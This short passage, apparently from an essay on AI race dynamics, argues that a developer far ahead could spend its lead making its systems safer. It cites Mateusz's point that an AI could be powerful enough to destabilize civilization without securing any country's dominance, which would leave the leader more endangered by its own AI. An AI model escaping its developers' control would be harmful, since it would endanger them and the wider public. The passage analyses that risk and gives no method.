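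Control over AI may improve as AI does, and a leader far enough ahead could use some of its lead to make its systems safer. It would have less time for that if it feared a rival was close behind or about to attack. Mateusz points out that an AI could be powerful enough to destabilize civilization without being able to secure one country's dominance. The leader might then be in more danger from its own AI than from the foreign programs it was suppressing.
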